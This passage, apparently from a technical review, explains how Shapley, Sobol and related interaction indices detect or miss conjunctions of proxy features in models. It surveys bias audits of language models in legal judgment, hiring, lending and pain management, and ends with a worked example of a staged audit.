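However, very different rules can have the same Shapley effects. For example, if a model treats three independent, equally common features alike, each must have a Shapley effect of one third, whatever rule the model uses to combine them.

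| Rule for three fair coin flips | First-order index of each | Shapley effect of each | Total index of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| AND | 14.3% | 33.3% | 57.1% |
| Parity | 0% | 33.3% | 100% |

For the AND, the Shapley effects also stay the same when the proxies become rarer, although the three-way Sobol index rises steeply. With independent inputs, an auditor can detect interactions by comparing a feature's Shapley effect with its first-order index, but needs values for sets of features to identify which ones interact.

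### Four ways to extend the Shapley value to sets

Several indices assign credit to pairs and larger sets as well as to single features. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that there are several because the natural counterparts of Shapley's four axioms for sets do not determine a unique index. Each index therefore needs a further principle.

A three-way AND shows how the indices differ. The baseline is a reference applicant with none of the proxies, and the quantity to explain is the extra point for an applicant who has all three. The payoff of a set of proxies is the extra credit for having only those proxies, so this is the three-player game again. The dividend is 1 for the triple and 0 for every smaller set.

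The Shapley interaction index also measures interactions in the presence of other features. For a pair, it takes the contrast

v(T with both) − v(T with the first) − v(T with the second) + v(T)

where T is a coalition that contains neither. To choose T, it fuses the pair into one player, draws a random order and takes whoever arrives earlier. In the AND, the contrast is 1 if the third proxy has already arrived and 0 otherwise, so each pair gets 1/2. The triple gets 1. With the single-feature values of 1/3, the total is 3.5, although the score rose by only 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues object to this inflation, which grows with the conjunction. For an AND of ten features, the pairs alone add up to 5.

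The Shapley-Taylor index assigns values to feature sets up to a maximum size chosen by the user. Sets below that size keep their own dividends, and sets of that size also share the dividends of all larger sets. Suppose the maximum is two and a conjunction of three proxies is worth one point. If the proxies are added one at a time, the last two receive the point. Each pair comes last in a third of the orderings, so it gets 1/3. Single proxies get nothing, and the values add up to 1.

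Faith-Shap uses regression to find values for small sets whose sums come as close as possible to the payoff of every coalition, with an exact match for the empty and full coalitions. In the AND of three proxies, let *a* be the value of each single proxy and *b* the value of each pair. The exact match for the full coalition requires 3a + 3b = 1. Coalitions of one and two proxies both have a payoff of 0, while their predicted payoffs are *a* and 2a + b, respectively. With three players, the method weights both sizes equally, and the best fit is a = −1/6 and b = 1/2.

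*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) introduces a fourth family, n-Shapley values. These are the ordinary Shapley values at n = 1 and the full set of dividends when n equals the number of features. At n = 2, each pair's value is its Shapley interaction index, and each feature's value is its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pairs' values. Here, each feature gets −1/6 and each pair gets 1/2, the same as under Faith-Shap. The two methods differ for an AND of four features. Faith-Shap gives each pair 0.30 and each feature −0.20, while 2-Shapley values are 0.33 and −0.25.

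Dhamdhere and colleagues apply the same subtraction to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃ and report a single-feature effect of 1 − c/3. Their formula gives 1 − c/6, so the effect turns negative when c exceeds 6 instead of 3. Their criticism still holds because no feature in that model lowers the output when c is positive.

### What a cap on the order hides

An auditor usually caps the order at two to keep the explanation short. The next table adds two rules that also give one point to an applicant with all three proxies. One gives a third of a point for each proxy, and the other gives one point to an applicant with at least two of the three.

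| Index, with an all-absent baseline | Sum, a third of a point each | At least two of three | AND of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend of each single / each pair / the triple | 1/3, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Shapley value of each single | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley interaction index of each pair / the triple | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | 1/2, 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor capped at two: each single / each pair | 1/3, 0 | 0, 1/3 | 0, 1/3 |
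| Faith-Shap capped at two: each single / each pair | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 | −1/6, 1/2 |

Shapley-Taylor capped at order two gives the same values for a rule that requires all three proxies and a rule that requires at least two. Faith-Shap with the same cap distinguishes these rules, but it gives the "at least two" rule the same values as a sum, with no interaction. Dhamdhere and colleagues call the triple's value of −2 under that rule non-intuitive, but it makes sense as a dividend because, when all three proxies are present, the three pairs contribute 1 each and the triple must subtract 2 to bring the total to 1.

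The problem is worse for longer conjunctions. For an AND of ten proxies, Shapley-Taylor capped at two divides the point equally among 45 pairs, so each gets 0.02 and could easily fall below a reporting threshold. Faith-Shap gives each pair 0.05 and each single proxy −0.15. An auditor could take the negative values to mean that each proxy counts against applicants, although having a proxy never lowers anyone's score.

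Tsai and colleagues argue that Shapley-Taylor favours the highest order too much. In their example, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes one unit, and each pair loses 0.2 units through poor cooperation. The whole group produces nothing, since 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0, and Shapley-Taylor capped at order two gives zero to every person and every pair. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.19, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the example. This is a strong argument for using Faith-Shap to summarise a model within a fixed order. But an auditor looking for a conjunction wants to know whether a particular set matters as a set, and Shapley-Taylor measures exactly this below the cap, because it does not change the dividends there.

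Computing the dividend of a suspected set also takes fewer model queries. With a baseline, the dividend of three features takes eight queries, however many other features the model has. According to Fumagalli and colleagues, Shapley values and the indices that average over coalitions require the payoffs of all 2^d coalitions, or an approximation. Large-scale searches rely on such approximations, but an auditor who already suspects three proxies can compute their dividend exactly.

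### Why the baseline gives one term and coin flips give seven

With the all-absent baseline, the whole AND sits in the triple, while with fair coin flips the seven Sobol indices are equal. The two results describe the same rule but compare the applicant with different populations. Suppose each proxy occurs independently with probability p. For an applicant with all three, the dividend of a set S is

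p^(3−|S|) × (1 − p)^|S|

At p = 0.5, all seven dividends are 0.125. At p = 0.1, the triple's dividend is 0.729, each pair's is 0.081 and each single proxy's is 0.009. As p approaches zero, the triple's dividend approaches 1 and the others vanish, so an all-absent baseline is the limiting case of very rare proxies. Dividing the dividends by their sum, 1 − p³, gives the Sobol indices of the AND, so the triple's share of the variance also approaches 1 as p approaches zero.

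The baseline suits an AND but not every rule. For the parity of three proxies, the dividends are 1 for each single proxy, −2 for each pair and 4 for the triple, whereas all the variance belongs to the triple if the proxies are fair coin flips. The dividends for the AND also depend on the baseline. If the auditor explains an applicant with no proxies against a reference applicant who has all three, the dividends are −1 for each single proxy, 1 for each pair and −1 for the triple.

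Dividends also keep their sign, so they can distinguish AND from OR, which Sobol indices cannot do when the inputs are fair coin flips. For an applicant with all three proxies, each pair of proxies has a positive dividend under AND and a negative one under OR, because under OR a second proxy adds less than the first.

### Credit for features the model does not use

Shapley effects became popular partly because they are never negative and always add up to 1, even when inputs are correlated. Song and colleagues recommended them for correlated inputs in 2016. The indices from generalized functional ANOVA can be negative. For the model C − 0.5P, where C and P agree in 95% of applicants, the generalized indices are 157% for C and −57% for P, while the Shapley effects are 70% and 30%.

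However, Shapley effects can credit a feature that the model ignores. For the model that outputs C, the proxy P explains 81% of the variance on real applicants if it is added first and nothing if it is added after C. Averaging the two gives P a Shapley effect of 40.5%, although the model never uses it. P's own dividend is 0.81, and the dividend of the pair of P and C is −0.81. P receives half of that negative dividend, which removes only half of its false effect.

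Cho and Joseph derive the same result for normally distributed inputs, where the unused feature receives half the squared correlation. Monteiro and colleagues list this as a limitation of Shapley effects, along with their inability to distinguish interaction from dependence. Shapley interactions can also credit an unused feature. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that the Shapley-Taylor index assigns zero to an unused feature under marginal removal, but may not under conditional removal.

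The consequences for an audit can be serious. In the earlier example where C matches "P1 AND P2" for 95% of applicants, a model that outputs C gives each proxy a Shapley effect of 17%, so the proxies get a third of the credit for a decision that uses neither. The opposite mistake is also possible. The model C − 0.9P relies heavily on the proxy, but its Shapley effects are the same as those of the model that ignores it:

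| | Model outputs C | Model outputs C − 0.9P |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley effect of C | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Shapley effect of P | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Proportional marginal effect of C | 100% | 55.2% |
| Proportional marginal effect of P | 0% | 44.8% |

*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem by replacing the equal split with a proportional one. The last two rows show the resulting proportional marginal effects (PME). With two features, each receives credit in proportion to the variance it still explains once the other is known. In the first model those amounts are 0.19 for C and 0 for P, so C gets all the credit. In the second they are 1 and 0.81. With more features, the method still averages over orders of arrival but weights the orders unequally. Cho and Joseph illustrate the difference with x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃,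 where x₁ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.9. The Shapley effect of x₃ is 20%, and its PME is 0.00005%.

PME also has drawbacks. It requires a calculation over all 2^d subsets of features, and it assumes that the model's output has no random noise. When features almost duplicate each other, the split depends on very small quantities. If C and P agree in 99% of applicants and the model outputs C, then C adds 0.04 once P is known, and P adds nothing once C is known. Estimation error could easily hide that difference. If C and P always agree, both amounts are zero, and PME divides the credit equally.

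Cho and Joseph's method, PRIME, tries to fix the first two problems. It selects the features that seem to matter, then computes PME for those alone and gives the others zero. They tested it on a standard function with five active inputs and five unused copies of them, correlated with the originals at about 0.9. From 100 noisy observations, PRIME had an average relative error of 0.10, compared with 0.75 for PME with a noise correction. It typically evaluated 32 subsets instead of 1,024.

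PRIME's selection step is a weak point for finding conjunctions. It adds features one at a time, and the proof that it finds all the active ones assumes that at least one missing feature always improves the prediction when added by itself. An AND of common proxies satisfies this assumption and an AND of rare proxies barely does, but a parity of fair coin flips violates it. The theory also requires a unique smallest set of features that predicts the output. If C and P always agree, there are two such sets, and PRIME credits whichever feature its selection step happens to keep. PRIME also works only for continuous outputs, so it can't handle yes-or-no decisions. Monteiro and colleagues estimate Shapley effects for yes-or-no events with more than ten correlated inputs, but those effects can still credit unused features.

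Ferrere and colleagues describe another solution, which applies Shapley's equal split to the components of generalized functional ANOVA. When that decomposition is unique, an unused feature has no component, so it receives no credit. In the model C − 0.9P, the component of P is −0.9P, so the auditor sees the proxy's full influence. However, the components are still hard to estimate when some feature combinations are rare.

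None of these replacements recovers the information about interactions. In a three-way AND with equally common, independent proxies, each proxy gets one third under PME and PRIME, as it does under Shapley effects.

### When is one number per feature enough?

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, prove that SHAP fully describes a model only if its functional ANOVA decomposition contains no interactions, and that Faith-Shap capped at order k does so only if there are no interactions above order k. To check this in practice, an auditor can train an additive model, which sums a separate function of each feature, on the same data. If the additive model matches the original model's accuracy, Enouen and Liu consider SHAP trustworthy for that dataset. Their method, InstaSHAP, trains an additive model on partly masked inputs so that its components give the Shapley values directly.

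The original network classified photographs of birds into 200 species with 65.0% accuracy, while an additive model of image patches reached only 33.2%. Allowing interactions within blocks of nine neighbouring patches raised the second figure to 46.8%, so the network may have used longer-range or more complex combinations. The gap was smaller on tabular data, and a few low-order interactions closed it. A neural network predicted which trees cover a plot of land with 80.4% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for an additive model and 82.2% for a model that included those interactions.

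A large gap is a good reason to distrust single-feature scores, although weaker training of the additive model could also cause it. A small gap is much weaker evidence that the scores can be trusted. In the hiring score with rare proxies, an additive model explains about 99.6% of the variance, so the check would pass despite the conjunction. An additive score with a threshold can also reproduce the yes-or-no decisions of an AND exactly. The model that outputs C is additive, so it passes perfectly, but if C and P agree in 95% of applicants, conditional SHAP gives the unused proxy 45% of the credit for an applicant with C = P = 1. Under Enouen and Liu's theory, this is a redundant interaction, in which two features contain the same information. An additive model can still be accurate when such an interaction is present, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the interaction.

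Another approach is to look for groups of cases in which the choice of method makes no difference. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge et al., 2026) shows that explanations of the same kind disagree only because they treat interactions or dependence between features differently. Its method splits the data into regions where both sources of disagreement are small. In its example, the model contains the term 3X₁X₂, where X₂ is either 1 or −1. Over the whole population, X₁ has no effect by itself but a large effect once X₂ is known. Within each group defined by X₂, every method gives the same effect for X₁, which is 3X₁ when X₂ is 1 and −3X₁ when X₂ is −1.

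For the hiring score, two splits would be enough, first on P3 and then on P2. Among applicants without P3, the other proxies have no effect on the score, and among those with P3 but not P2, P1 has no effect. Among those with both, P1 has an effect of one full point under every method, and the splits that define this group identify P2 and P3 as the other members of the conjunction. However, if each proxy occurs in one applicant in ten, this group contains only 1% of applicants, and isolating it would reduce the average disagreement very little.

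## What have measurements of interactions in trained models found?

Interactions are common in trained models, but many are legitimate, such as those between the cards in a poker hand. Few studies have combined measurements of interactions with human judgements of which features are acceptable.

### An audit of legal language models

The closest study is *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), a study of language models that read a short legal case and name the crime. Two senior legal experts picked ten informative phrases in each case, and 16 legal experts and volunteers then voted on whether each phrase was relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. Relevant phrases give the direct reason for the judgment, such as what the defendant did. Irrelevant phrases include the time of day and the defendant's mood. Forbidden phrases are misleading details, usually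 another person's actions. Relevant phrases are intended cues, and irrelevant and forbidden phrases are proxies.

The researchers masked the ten phrases in every combination, giving 1,024 versions of each case, and recorded the log-odds of the model's original answer for each. They wrote these scores as sums of AND and OR effects. An AND effect counts only when every phrase in its set is present, while an OR effect counts when at least one is. The AND effects are dividends with an all-masked baseline, and the OR effects are calculated the same way with masked and unmasked swapped. Since there are about twice as many possible effects as scores, many sets of effects fit the scores exactly, and the researchers chose the set with the smallest total absolute effect.

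Any function of ten yes-or-no inputs has a perfect fit of this kind, whatever happens inside the model, although the study treats the fit as partial evidence that the effects are the patterns the model uses. Only about 0.5% of the effects were large, which is more informative, but choosing the smallest total favours that outcome.

An AND effect counts as reliable if its phrases include at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. The study divides each OR effect equally among its phrases and counts the relevant phrases' share as reliable. It applied these rules to two general-purpose models with 14 billion parameters (versions of Qwen and DeepSeek) and two legal models, SaulLM (7 billion) and BAI-Law (13 billion). For each task, it used 100 random cases from English or Chinese legal datasets.

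Unreliable interactions accounted for over half of the total absolute effect. Large effects that cancel each other still count toward this share. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, more than 60% of the total absolute effect cancelled out.

In one of the study's examples, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites Charlie, who is slightly injured. Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie dies. SaulLM correctly identified Andy's crime as assault, and the phrases "slightly injured" and "bit" raised its score for that answer by 0.47 and 0.33. But three phrases that describe what Bob did also affected the score: "with a shovel" raised it by 0.93, "injuring" raised it by 0.19 and "death" lowered it by 1.04. Only 41.5% of the total effect was reliable for SaulLM, compared with 44.5% for BAI-Law.

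The unreliable effects listed for this case all come from single phrases, so they are evidence of reliance on single proxies, not on a conjunction. The three effects from Bob's actions nearly cancel, raising SaulLM's score by a combined 0.08, but they add 2.16 to the total absolute effect.

A second example is closer to a spurious conjunction. Andy, a judge, is walking home after a day's work when two men with a knife rob him. SaulLM identified the crime as robbery, and an AND interaction between Andy's occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" contributed 0.22 to the score. When the researchers made Andy a volunteer, the interaction contributed only 0.06 and the model's answer changed to "Not mentioned". The answer also changed when Andy was a programmer, but not when he was a lawyer or a policeman.

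All 16 annotators had labelled the occupation and "a day's work" irrelevant, so two proxies affected the score in combination with an intended cue. The study doesn't establish that this combination changed the answer, because the occupation also had an effect of 0.19 by itself. One could test this by masking "a day's work" and changing the occupation again. If the combination is responsible, the change should then matter less.

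### What the reliability rule counts

The study classifies the conjunction in the robbery case as reliable because it includes the relevant phrase "belongings" and no forbidden phrase. The overall reliable share also stayed between about 81% and 84% for all five occupations even though the answer changed, so an auditor who looked only at this share would have missed the problem.

The rule is too strict about forbidden phrases. It treats any AND that includes one as unreliable, whatever the other phrases are. But a model has to combine phrases about Bob to work out correctly that Bob caused the death and that Andy is therefore guilty only of assault. The rule would count those combinations as errors.

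The reliable share also depends heavily on how many phrases have each label. The assault case has four relevant, two irrelevant and four forbidden phrases, while the robbery case has three relevant phrases and seven irrelevant ones. Counting the possible AND sets shows how differently the rule treats the two cases:

| AND sets that the rule counts as reliable | Assault case | Robbery case |
|---|---|---|
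| Single phrases | 40% | 30% |
| Pairs | 31% | 53% |
| Triples | 17% | 71% |
| All sets | 6% | 88% |

A model whose effects were spread evenly over single phrases would score 40% in the assault case, close to the 41.5% and 44.5% that the study found. The difference between the two cases may therefore be due more to the labels than to the models. It would be fairer to compare each result with the score the same effects would give if the labels were shuffled among the phrases.

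The study also found that most effects involved few phrases, and concluded that this challenges the belief that language models can reason in long chains. But the models were told to give the charge in one word, so they had no chance to write out their reasoning. The models were also small and are now dated. The result does not describe the models of late 2026, which can reason at length before they answer.

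The study shows that the outputs of these four models responded to phrases that lawyers consider improper reasons, but it provides much less evidence that the models relied on combinations of such phrases.

### Do models learn conjunctions or simpler shortcuts?

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives two common explanations for why models learn proxies. One is that training rewards correct answers however the model reaches them, and tends to find the easiest rule first. The other is that a proxy can be less noisy than the intended cue, and so predict better in the training data. Both explanations suggest that a model will learn a conjunction of proxies only if no single proxy predicts nearly as well.

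*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves a related result for a task whose intended cue is itself an interaction. The label is the exclusive-or of two features, a third, spurious feature agrees with the label in nearly every case, and all other features are noise. A two-layer network can learn the exclusive-or from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of features if the spurious feature is absent. When the spurious feature is present, the same amount of training produces a network that is right in nearly all cases where that feature agrees with the label and wrong in nearly all others.

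The proof follows the network's weights through training. The spurious feature predicts the label by itself, so its weight starts growing immediately. Neither feature in the exclusive-or predicts the label alone, so training pushes the network only weakly towards the rule until the network already combines them to some extent. Both parts grow exponentially at first, but the spurious part has a large head start. Once the network confidently gets most cases right, those cases barely change its weights, and the exclusive-or part nearly stops growing.

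The theorem requires the exceptions to become rarer as the number of features grows. In simulations with 100 features, the spurious feature still dominated when it was wrong in 10% of cases. When it was wrong more often, several neurons began to learn the exclusive-or after about 500 training steps, while others kept the spurious feature. According to the formula for the paper's simplified model of a single neuron, the exclusive-or grows about four times as fast with 10% exceptions as with 1%.

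If an auditor drew the features independently and analysed the decisions of a network that had learned only the spurious feature, that feature's first-order index would be close to 100%. The interaction index would be close to zero even though the task depends only on the interaction, so a small interaction index would be the warning sign in this case.

The theorem doesn't imply that networks avoid conjunctions of proxies. An AND is easier to learn than an exclusive-or because each of its features has its own effect, and training can start from those effects. In the toy experiment with stars and moons, where neither height nor side alone predicted the shape, a small network learned the combination. Models can learn such rules when no simpler rule works as well.

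Experiments with several shortcuts at once have mostly compared how strong the shortcuts are. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on five versions of a dataset: objects alone, with backgrounds, with watermarks, with both, and with backgrounds and two watermarks. They then tested the classifiers on images with misleading backgrounds, watermarks or both. The classifier trained with backgrounds did worst, and the one trained with watermarks did better. The classifier trained with both performed between those two, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to less reliance on the background.

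In this experiment, the two proxies seem to have partly replaced each other, which resembles an OR more than an AND. This also fits earlier work, cited in the same paper, which found that suppressing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. But the experiment compares classifiers trained on different data, so it does not measure an interaction within any of them. To measure one, researchers would test a single classifier on all four combinations of correct and misleading backgrounds and watermarks, and check whether the accuracy lost when both are misleading equals the sum of the losses when only one is.

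*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists more complex shortcuts among the field's open challenges. No one yet knows how often models learn conjunctions of proxies from ordinary training data.

### Audits that vary several attributes together

Some audits of decisions about people come closer to measuring such conjunctions. Researchers give a language model the same application many times, varying attributes such as race and gender in every combination. This makes the attributes independent, as the classical decomposition requires, so the researchers can calculate interactions from group averages. But estimating interactions requires large samples. With two races and two genders, the interaction is the difference between the racial gap for one gender and the racial gap for the other. Estimating it takes four times as many ratings as estimating the average racial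 gap with the same precision.

In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) aimed to separate interactions from additive effects. They created 10,000 fictional Indian personas with six attributes: gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, caste and religion. They drew the attributes independently, except that they paired caste only with religions in which it occurs. Thirteen open models answered 82 questionnaire items about every persona. For each pair of attribute values, the researchers compared the average answers with the sum of the two separate effects. In a balanced design with two attributes, the difference is exactly the functional ANOVA component of the pair.

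In each model, an average of about 22 of the 738 pairs tested (3.0%) had a statistically significant interaction. The largest effects in every model came from combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation. A second test, which changed the attributes of the same persona, confirmed this result. It also found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models, which the main sample was too small to detect.

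Many audits instead report a combination if its answers are further from the reference than those for either attribute alone. Two effects that simply add up in the same direction are enough to meet this criterion. It flagged 52 pairs per model, of which only about nine were also on the other list. Rahul and colleagues caution that they measured what models attribute to people, not harm, and that the direction of the interactions changed with the wording of the prompt.

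The same confusion between sums and interactions can arise in audits of decisions. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, had 18 models rate applicants for loans, jobs and rental housing on a scale from 0 to 100. The experiment crossed five two-valued attributes and collected 17,280 ratings. Averaged over age and citizenship, white men without degrees had the lowest ratings in all three settings, and Black women with degrees had the highest. The paper presents this as a pattern at the intersection of race, gender and education, but the separate effects explain almost all of it:

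| Difference in rating, in points | Credit | Hiring | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Black instead of white | 0.94 | 1.14 | 1.62 |
| Degree instead of no degree | 1.54 | 2.13 | 1.22 |
| Sum of the three effects | 3.01 | 3.64 | 3.56 |
| Gap between the two extreme groups | 2.94 | 3.66 | 3.56 |

All three attributes differ between the two groups, so interactions between pairs of attributes cancel out of the comparison. Any difference between the last two rows therefore comes from the three-way interaction or from rounding, and it is never more than 0.07 points. The difference is averaged over 18 models, so interactions with opposite signs in different models could still have cancelled. Chupilkin does not report the interactions between pairs, which could be calculated from the same data.

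*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested one such pair, race and gender. Six models played job seekers from four racial groups and two genders, with 120 scores per condition. The paper found no significant interaction for job adverts in inclusive language (p = 0.62) or for adverts with subtly exclusionary wording (p = 0.21). *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared models' ratings of résumés from six race-gender groups with their ratings of résumés without names. The effects varied by model, résumé type and group, and the largest was one model's penalty for white men on an HR résumé. This comparison measures the total effect of each group, so it doesn't show whether race and gender interact.

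Other large audits cross the attributes but don't report their interaction. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 24 configurations of 17 models medical cases that crossed four races with two sexes. They compared each group with white men, and none of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing.

These results still limit how large an interaction could be. On one set of 50 cases, 237 of 238 differences in rated pain were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The race-by-sex interaction for Black women combines three of these differences, so if each is within a quarter of a point of zero, the interaction is at most three quarters of a point. The limits are much looser for opioid prescriptions. The first of the two studies could not rule out differences of about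 20 percentage points for a single group.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used names to signal race and gender in job applications, loan applications and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models and found no significant difference in any of 36 planned comparisons. The comparisons tested race and gender separately, not in combination.

In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, incomplete crossing left names correlated with applications, which produced a false interaction between race and the wording of the instructions. After the rewording, applicants with Black names appeared to lose 0.32 rating points, but the schedule had accidentally paired these names with weaker applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01 points.

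*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of applications per model to measure racial bias in 14 models, and measured gender bias separately. Models that favoured Black-sounding names also tended to favour female ones. This correlation across models doesn't show how any one model treats Black women in particular.

A proxy can also interact with an intended cue, as when a model penalises a missing skill more heavily in women than in men. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) tests for this by fitting a regression in which the weight of each qualification can differ between groups. Audits that only test combinations of demographic attributes can't detect such effects.

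### Has anyone planted a conjunction and tried to find it?

The most convincing test of the indices would be to plant a known conjunction of proxies in a model and see whether the indices recover it. Rahul and colleagues did something similar with their questionnaire data. They built 150 synthetic datasets that kept each attribute's separate effect but contained no interactions. Their method wrongly reported an average of 0.09 interacting pairs per dataset, while the common criterion reported 66.1. When they added interactions of known size, their method found 84% of them, while the common criterion found 32%, even with the same improved significance test.

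The results were less clean when they rounded the answers to the steps of a questionnaire scale, because rounding creates interactions of its own, as a threshold does. Their method then reported at least one false interaction in 20% of datasets, compared with at least 73% for each of the three published alternatives they tested.

This is good evidence that comparing averages with an additive prediction can detect interactions between pairs. But the researchers planted the interactions in the answers, not in a model, and they did not test sets of three or more attributes. Vohra and Ravikiran also planted disparities of known size, each involving a single attribute, in the triage rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero.

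Other tests use known formulas, and some show that an index can miss interactions. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) considers a general version of the "at least two of three" rule, which outputs 1 when at least half of the features are present. The Shapley interaction index of every pair is again zero. Coalitions where the output changes only if both features join cancel those where either feature is enough, because the two cases have equal weight and opposite signs. The same happens for every "at least k of n" rule except OR and AND. An auditor who relied on this index could find interactions in a model that requires all ten proxies, but would see no pairwise interaction if the model required any nine of them.

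In a simulation, TreeHFD recovered two known interactions from tree models fitted to correlated data, which comes closer to the test that is needed. But both interactions were pairs, and both were part of the true relationship the trees were meant to learn. No published experiment appears to have trained a model to rely on a known conjunction of proxies when an intended cue was also available, and then checked whether Sobol or Shapley indices recover the conjunction.

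This gap is serious because the method has no measured error rate. The formulas give the indices of a perfect AND, but a trained model may learn only an approximation of the rule, or a single proxy that works almost as well. The experiment would not be difficult with three yes-or-no proxies. A researcher could query all eight profiles to confirm what the model had learned, then vary how rare the proxies are and how closely they follow the intended cue, and record how often the indices identify the conjunction.

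## How would an audit for spurious conjunctions run from start to finish?

No published standard describes an audit for spurious conjunctions. The Alan Turing Institute's *Interaction Effects* page, part of a catalogue of techniques, lists only Sobol indices. The audit below illustrates how someone might use them.

The example audit uses the hiring score C + P1·P2·P3 again, this time with 20 yes-or-no features. Five are intended cues, but only the skills test, C, affects the score. The other 15 are proxies, and only P1, P2 and P3 affect it. The auditor can query the model but doesn't know any of this.

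### Decisions before the first query

The auditor needs features that can change independently without producing absurd applicants. Project counts and client ratings can't, because a freelancer with no completed projects has no ratings. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* used every combination of its synthetic freelancers' attributes, but first merged the number of projects, the average rating and a platform badge into one feature with five plausible values. An auditor can do the same with an employment gap and the dates around it, but a conjunction inside the merged feature will then look like the effect of a single feature.

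People who know the job then sort the features into intended cues and proxies. They should do this before anyone sees a result, so that nobody is tempted to relabel an embarrassing proxy as a cue. Experts won't always agree. In *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), 15 domain experts checked job criteria and pairs of résumés that differed in known qualifications, and average agreement was 81%. If a feature's label is in dispute, the auditor can test the proxies as a group with and without that feature, which takes one extra table of queries.

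The output should be an unrounded score, or a logit if the model gives probabilities, because a yes-or-no answer can hide large changes in the score. Roy and colleagues had four language models judge 210 résumés. For a software engineering job, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100 when they removed three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. The model shortlisted every version every time, so an auditor who saw only its decisions would have concluded that none of the six qualifications mattered.

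If the employer ranks candidates side by side, the auditor should test that format too. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* found that demographic attributes influenced rankings more than individual scores. The auditor should also randomize the order of candidates, because their position can affect the ranking. Roy and colleagues found that models favoured the second of two résumés, while Vohra and Ravikiran found a small advantage for the first of four candidates.

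The last decision is the input distribution. Here every feature is an independent fair coin flip.

### Three steps and 40,000 queries

The audit first applies pick-freeze sampling to all 15 proxies as one group, which takes 6,000 queries with 2,000 invented applicants per table. The group's total and closed indices are both 30.4%, so the model depends on at least one proxy, and the proxies don't interact with the intended cues. These are the true values, and estimates from 2,000 rows would typically be off by one or two percentage points.

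To find out which proxies matter, the auditor redraws each one separately, which takes another 30,000 queries. P1, P2 and P3 each have a total index of 17.4%. The other 12 have an index of exactly zero, because redrawing them never changes the score.

*Design of Experiments for Screening* (Woods and Lewis, 2015) traces the practice of testing a group before its members to laboratories that pooled blood samples and tested individuals only when their pool was positive. Classical group screening sets all the features in a group high or low together and compares the average outputs, so effects with opposite signs can cancel. It also assumes that important interactions occur only between features with large effects of their own. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) still makes this assumption, although Woods and Lewis cite evidence from industrial experiments that it can fail. Total indices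 avoid both problems because they average squared changes and include every interaction.

Three proxies have only eight on/off combinations, so the auditor can now test all of them. Scoring 500 newly drawn applicants under each combination takes 4,000 queries. The average score is 1.5 when all three proxies are on and 0.5 under each of the other seven settings. The three-way contrast, which adds and subtracts the eight averages, is therefore 1. An OR of the three proxies would give the same contrast, so the auditor should also look at the eight averages themselves.

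| Step | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw all 15 proxies together | 6,000 | Proxies account for 30.4% of variance |
| Redraw each proxy separately | 30,000 | Only P1, P2 and P3 affect the score |
| Try every on/off setting of those three | 4,000 | Extra point only when all three are on |
| Whole audit | 40,000 | |

Using many applicants in the last step shows whether the rule applies to everyone. If the model gave the extra point only to people who had failed the skills test, the contrast would be 1 for about half of the 500 applicants and 0 for the rest.

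Fifteen proxies form 455 possible triples. Testing each triple separately with 2,000 rows of eight queries would take 7.28 million queries, or about 1.15 million if the auditor reused every query shared between triples. The staged audit needs fewer queries because the auditor discards 12 proxies before testing any combination.

With a real model, more than three proxies might remain after the second step. Six proxies would have 64 on/off settings and need 32,000 queries at 500 applicants per setting. But the queries from the second step also provide a superset index for every pair, so the auditor can first check which proxies interact. If the model contained two separate three-way conjunctions, the proxies would split into two groups of three with no interaction between the groups, and 8,000 queries would be enough.

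### The same audit with realistic applicants

If the auditor instead draws each proxy at its natural rate of 10%, only about two of 2,000 applicants have all three, and the group's total index falls to 0.4%, as calculated earlier. An auditor who ignores groups below 1% would then stop after the first step.

Lowering the threshold might work for this invented score, which always gives the same applicant the same result. It is riskier with a language model, whose answers can vary between identical requests. If this variation had a standard deviation of 0.05 points, it would give every feature, even those the model ignores, a total index of about 1%.

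With fair coins, one applicant in eight triggers the rule, but the mix of applicants is no longer realistic. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* deliberately makes the same trade-off, using synthetic profiles that break the correlations found in real data. The profiles are unrepresentative, but the aim is to isolate how the model weighs each attribute.

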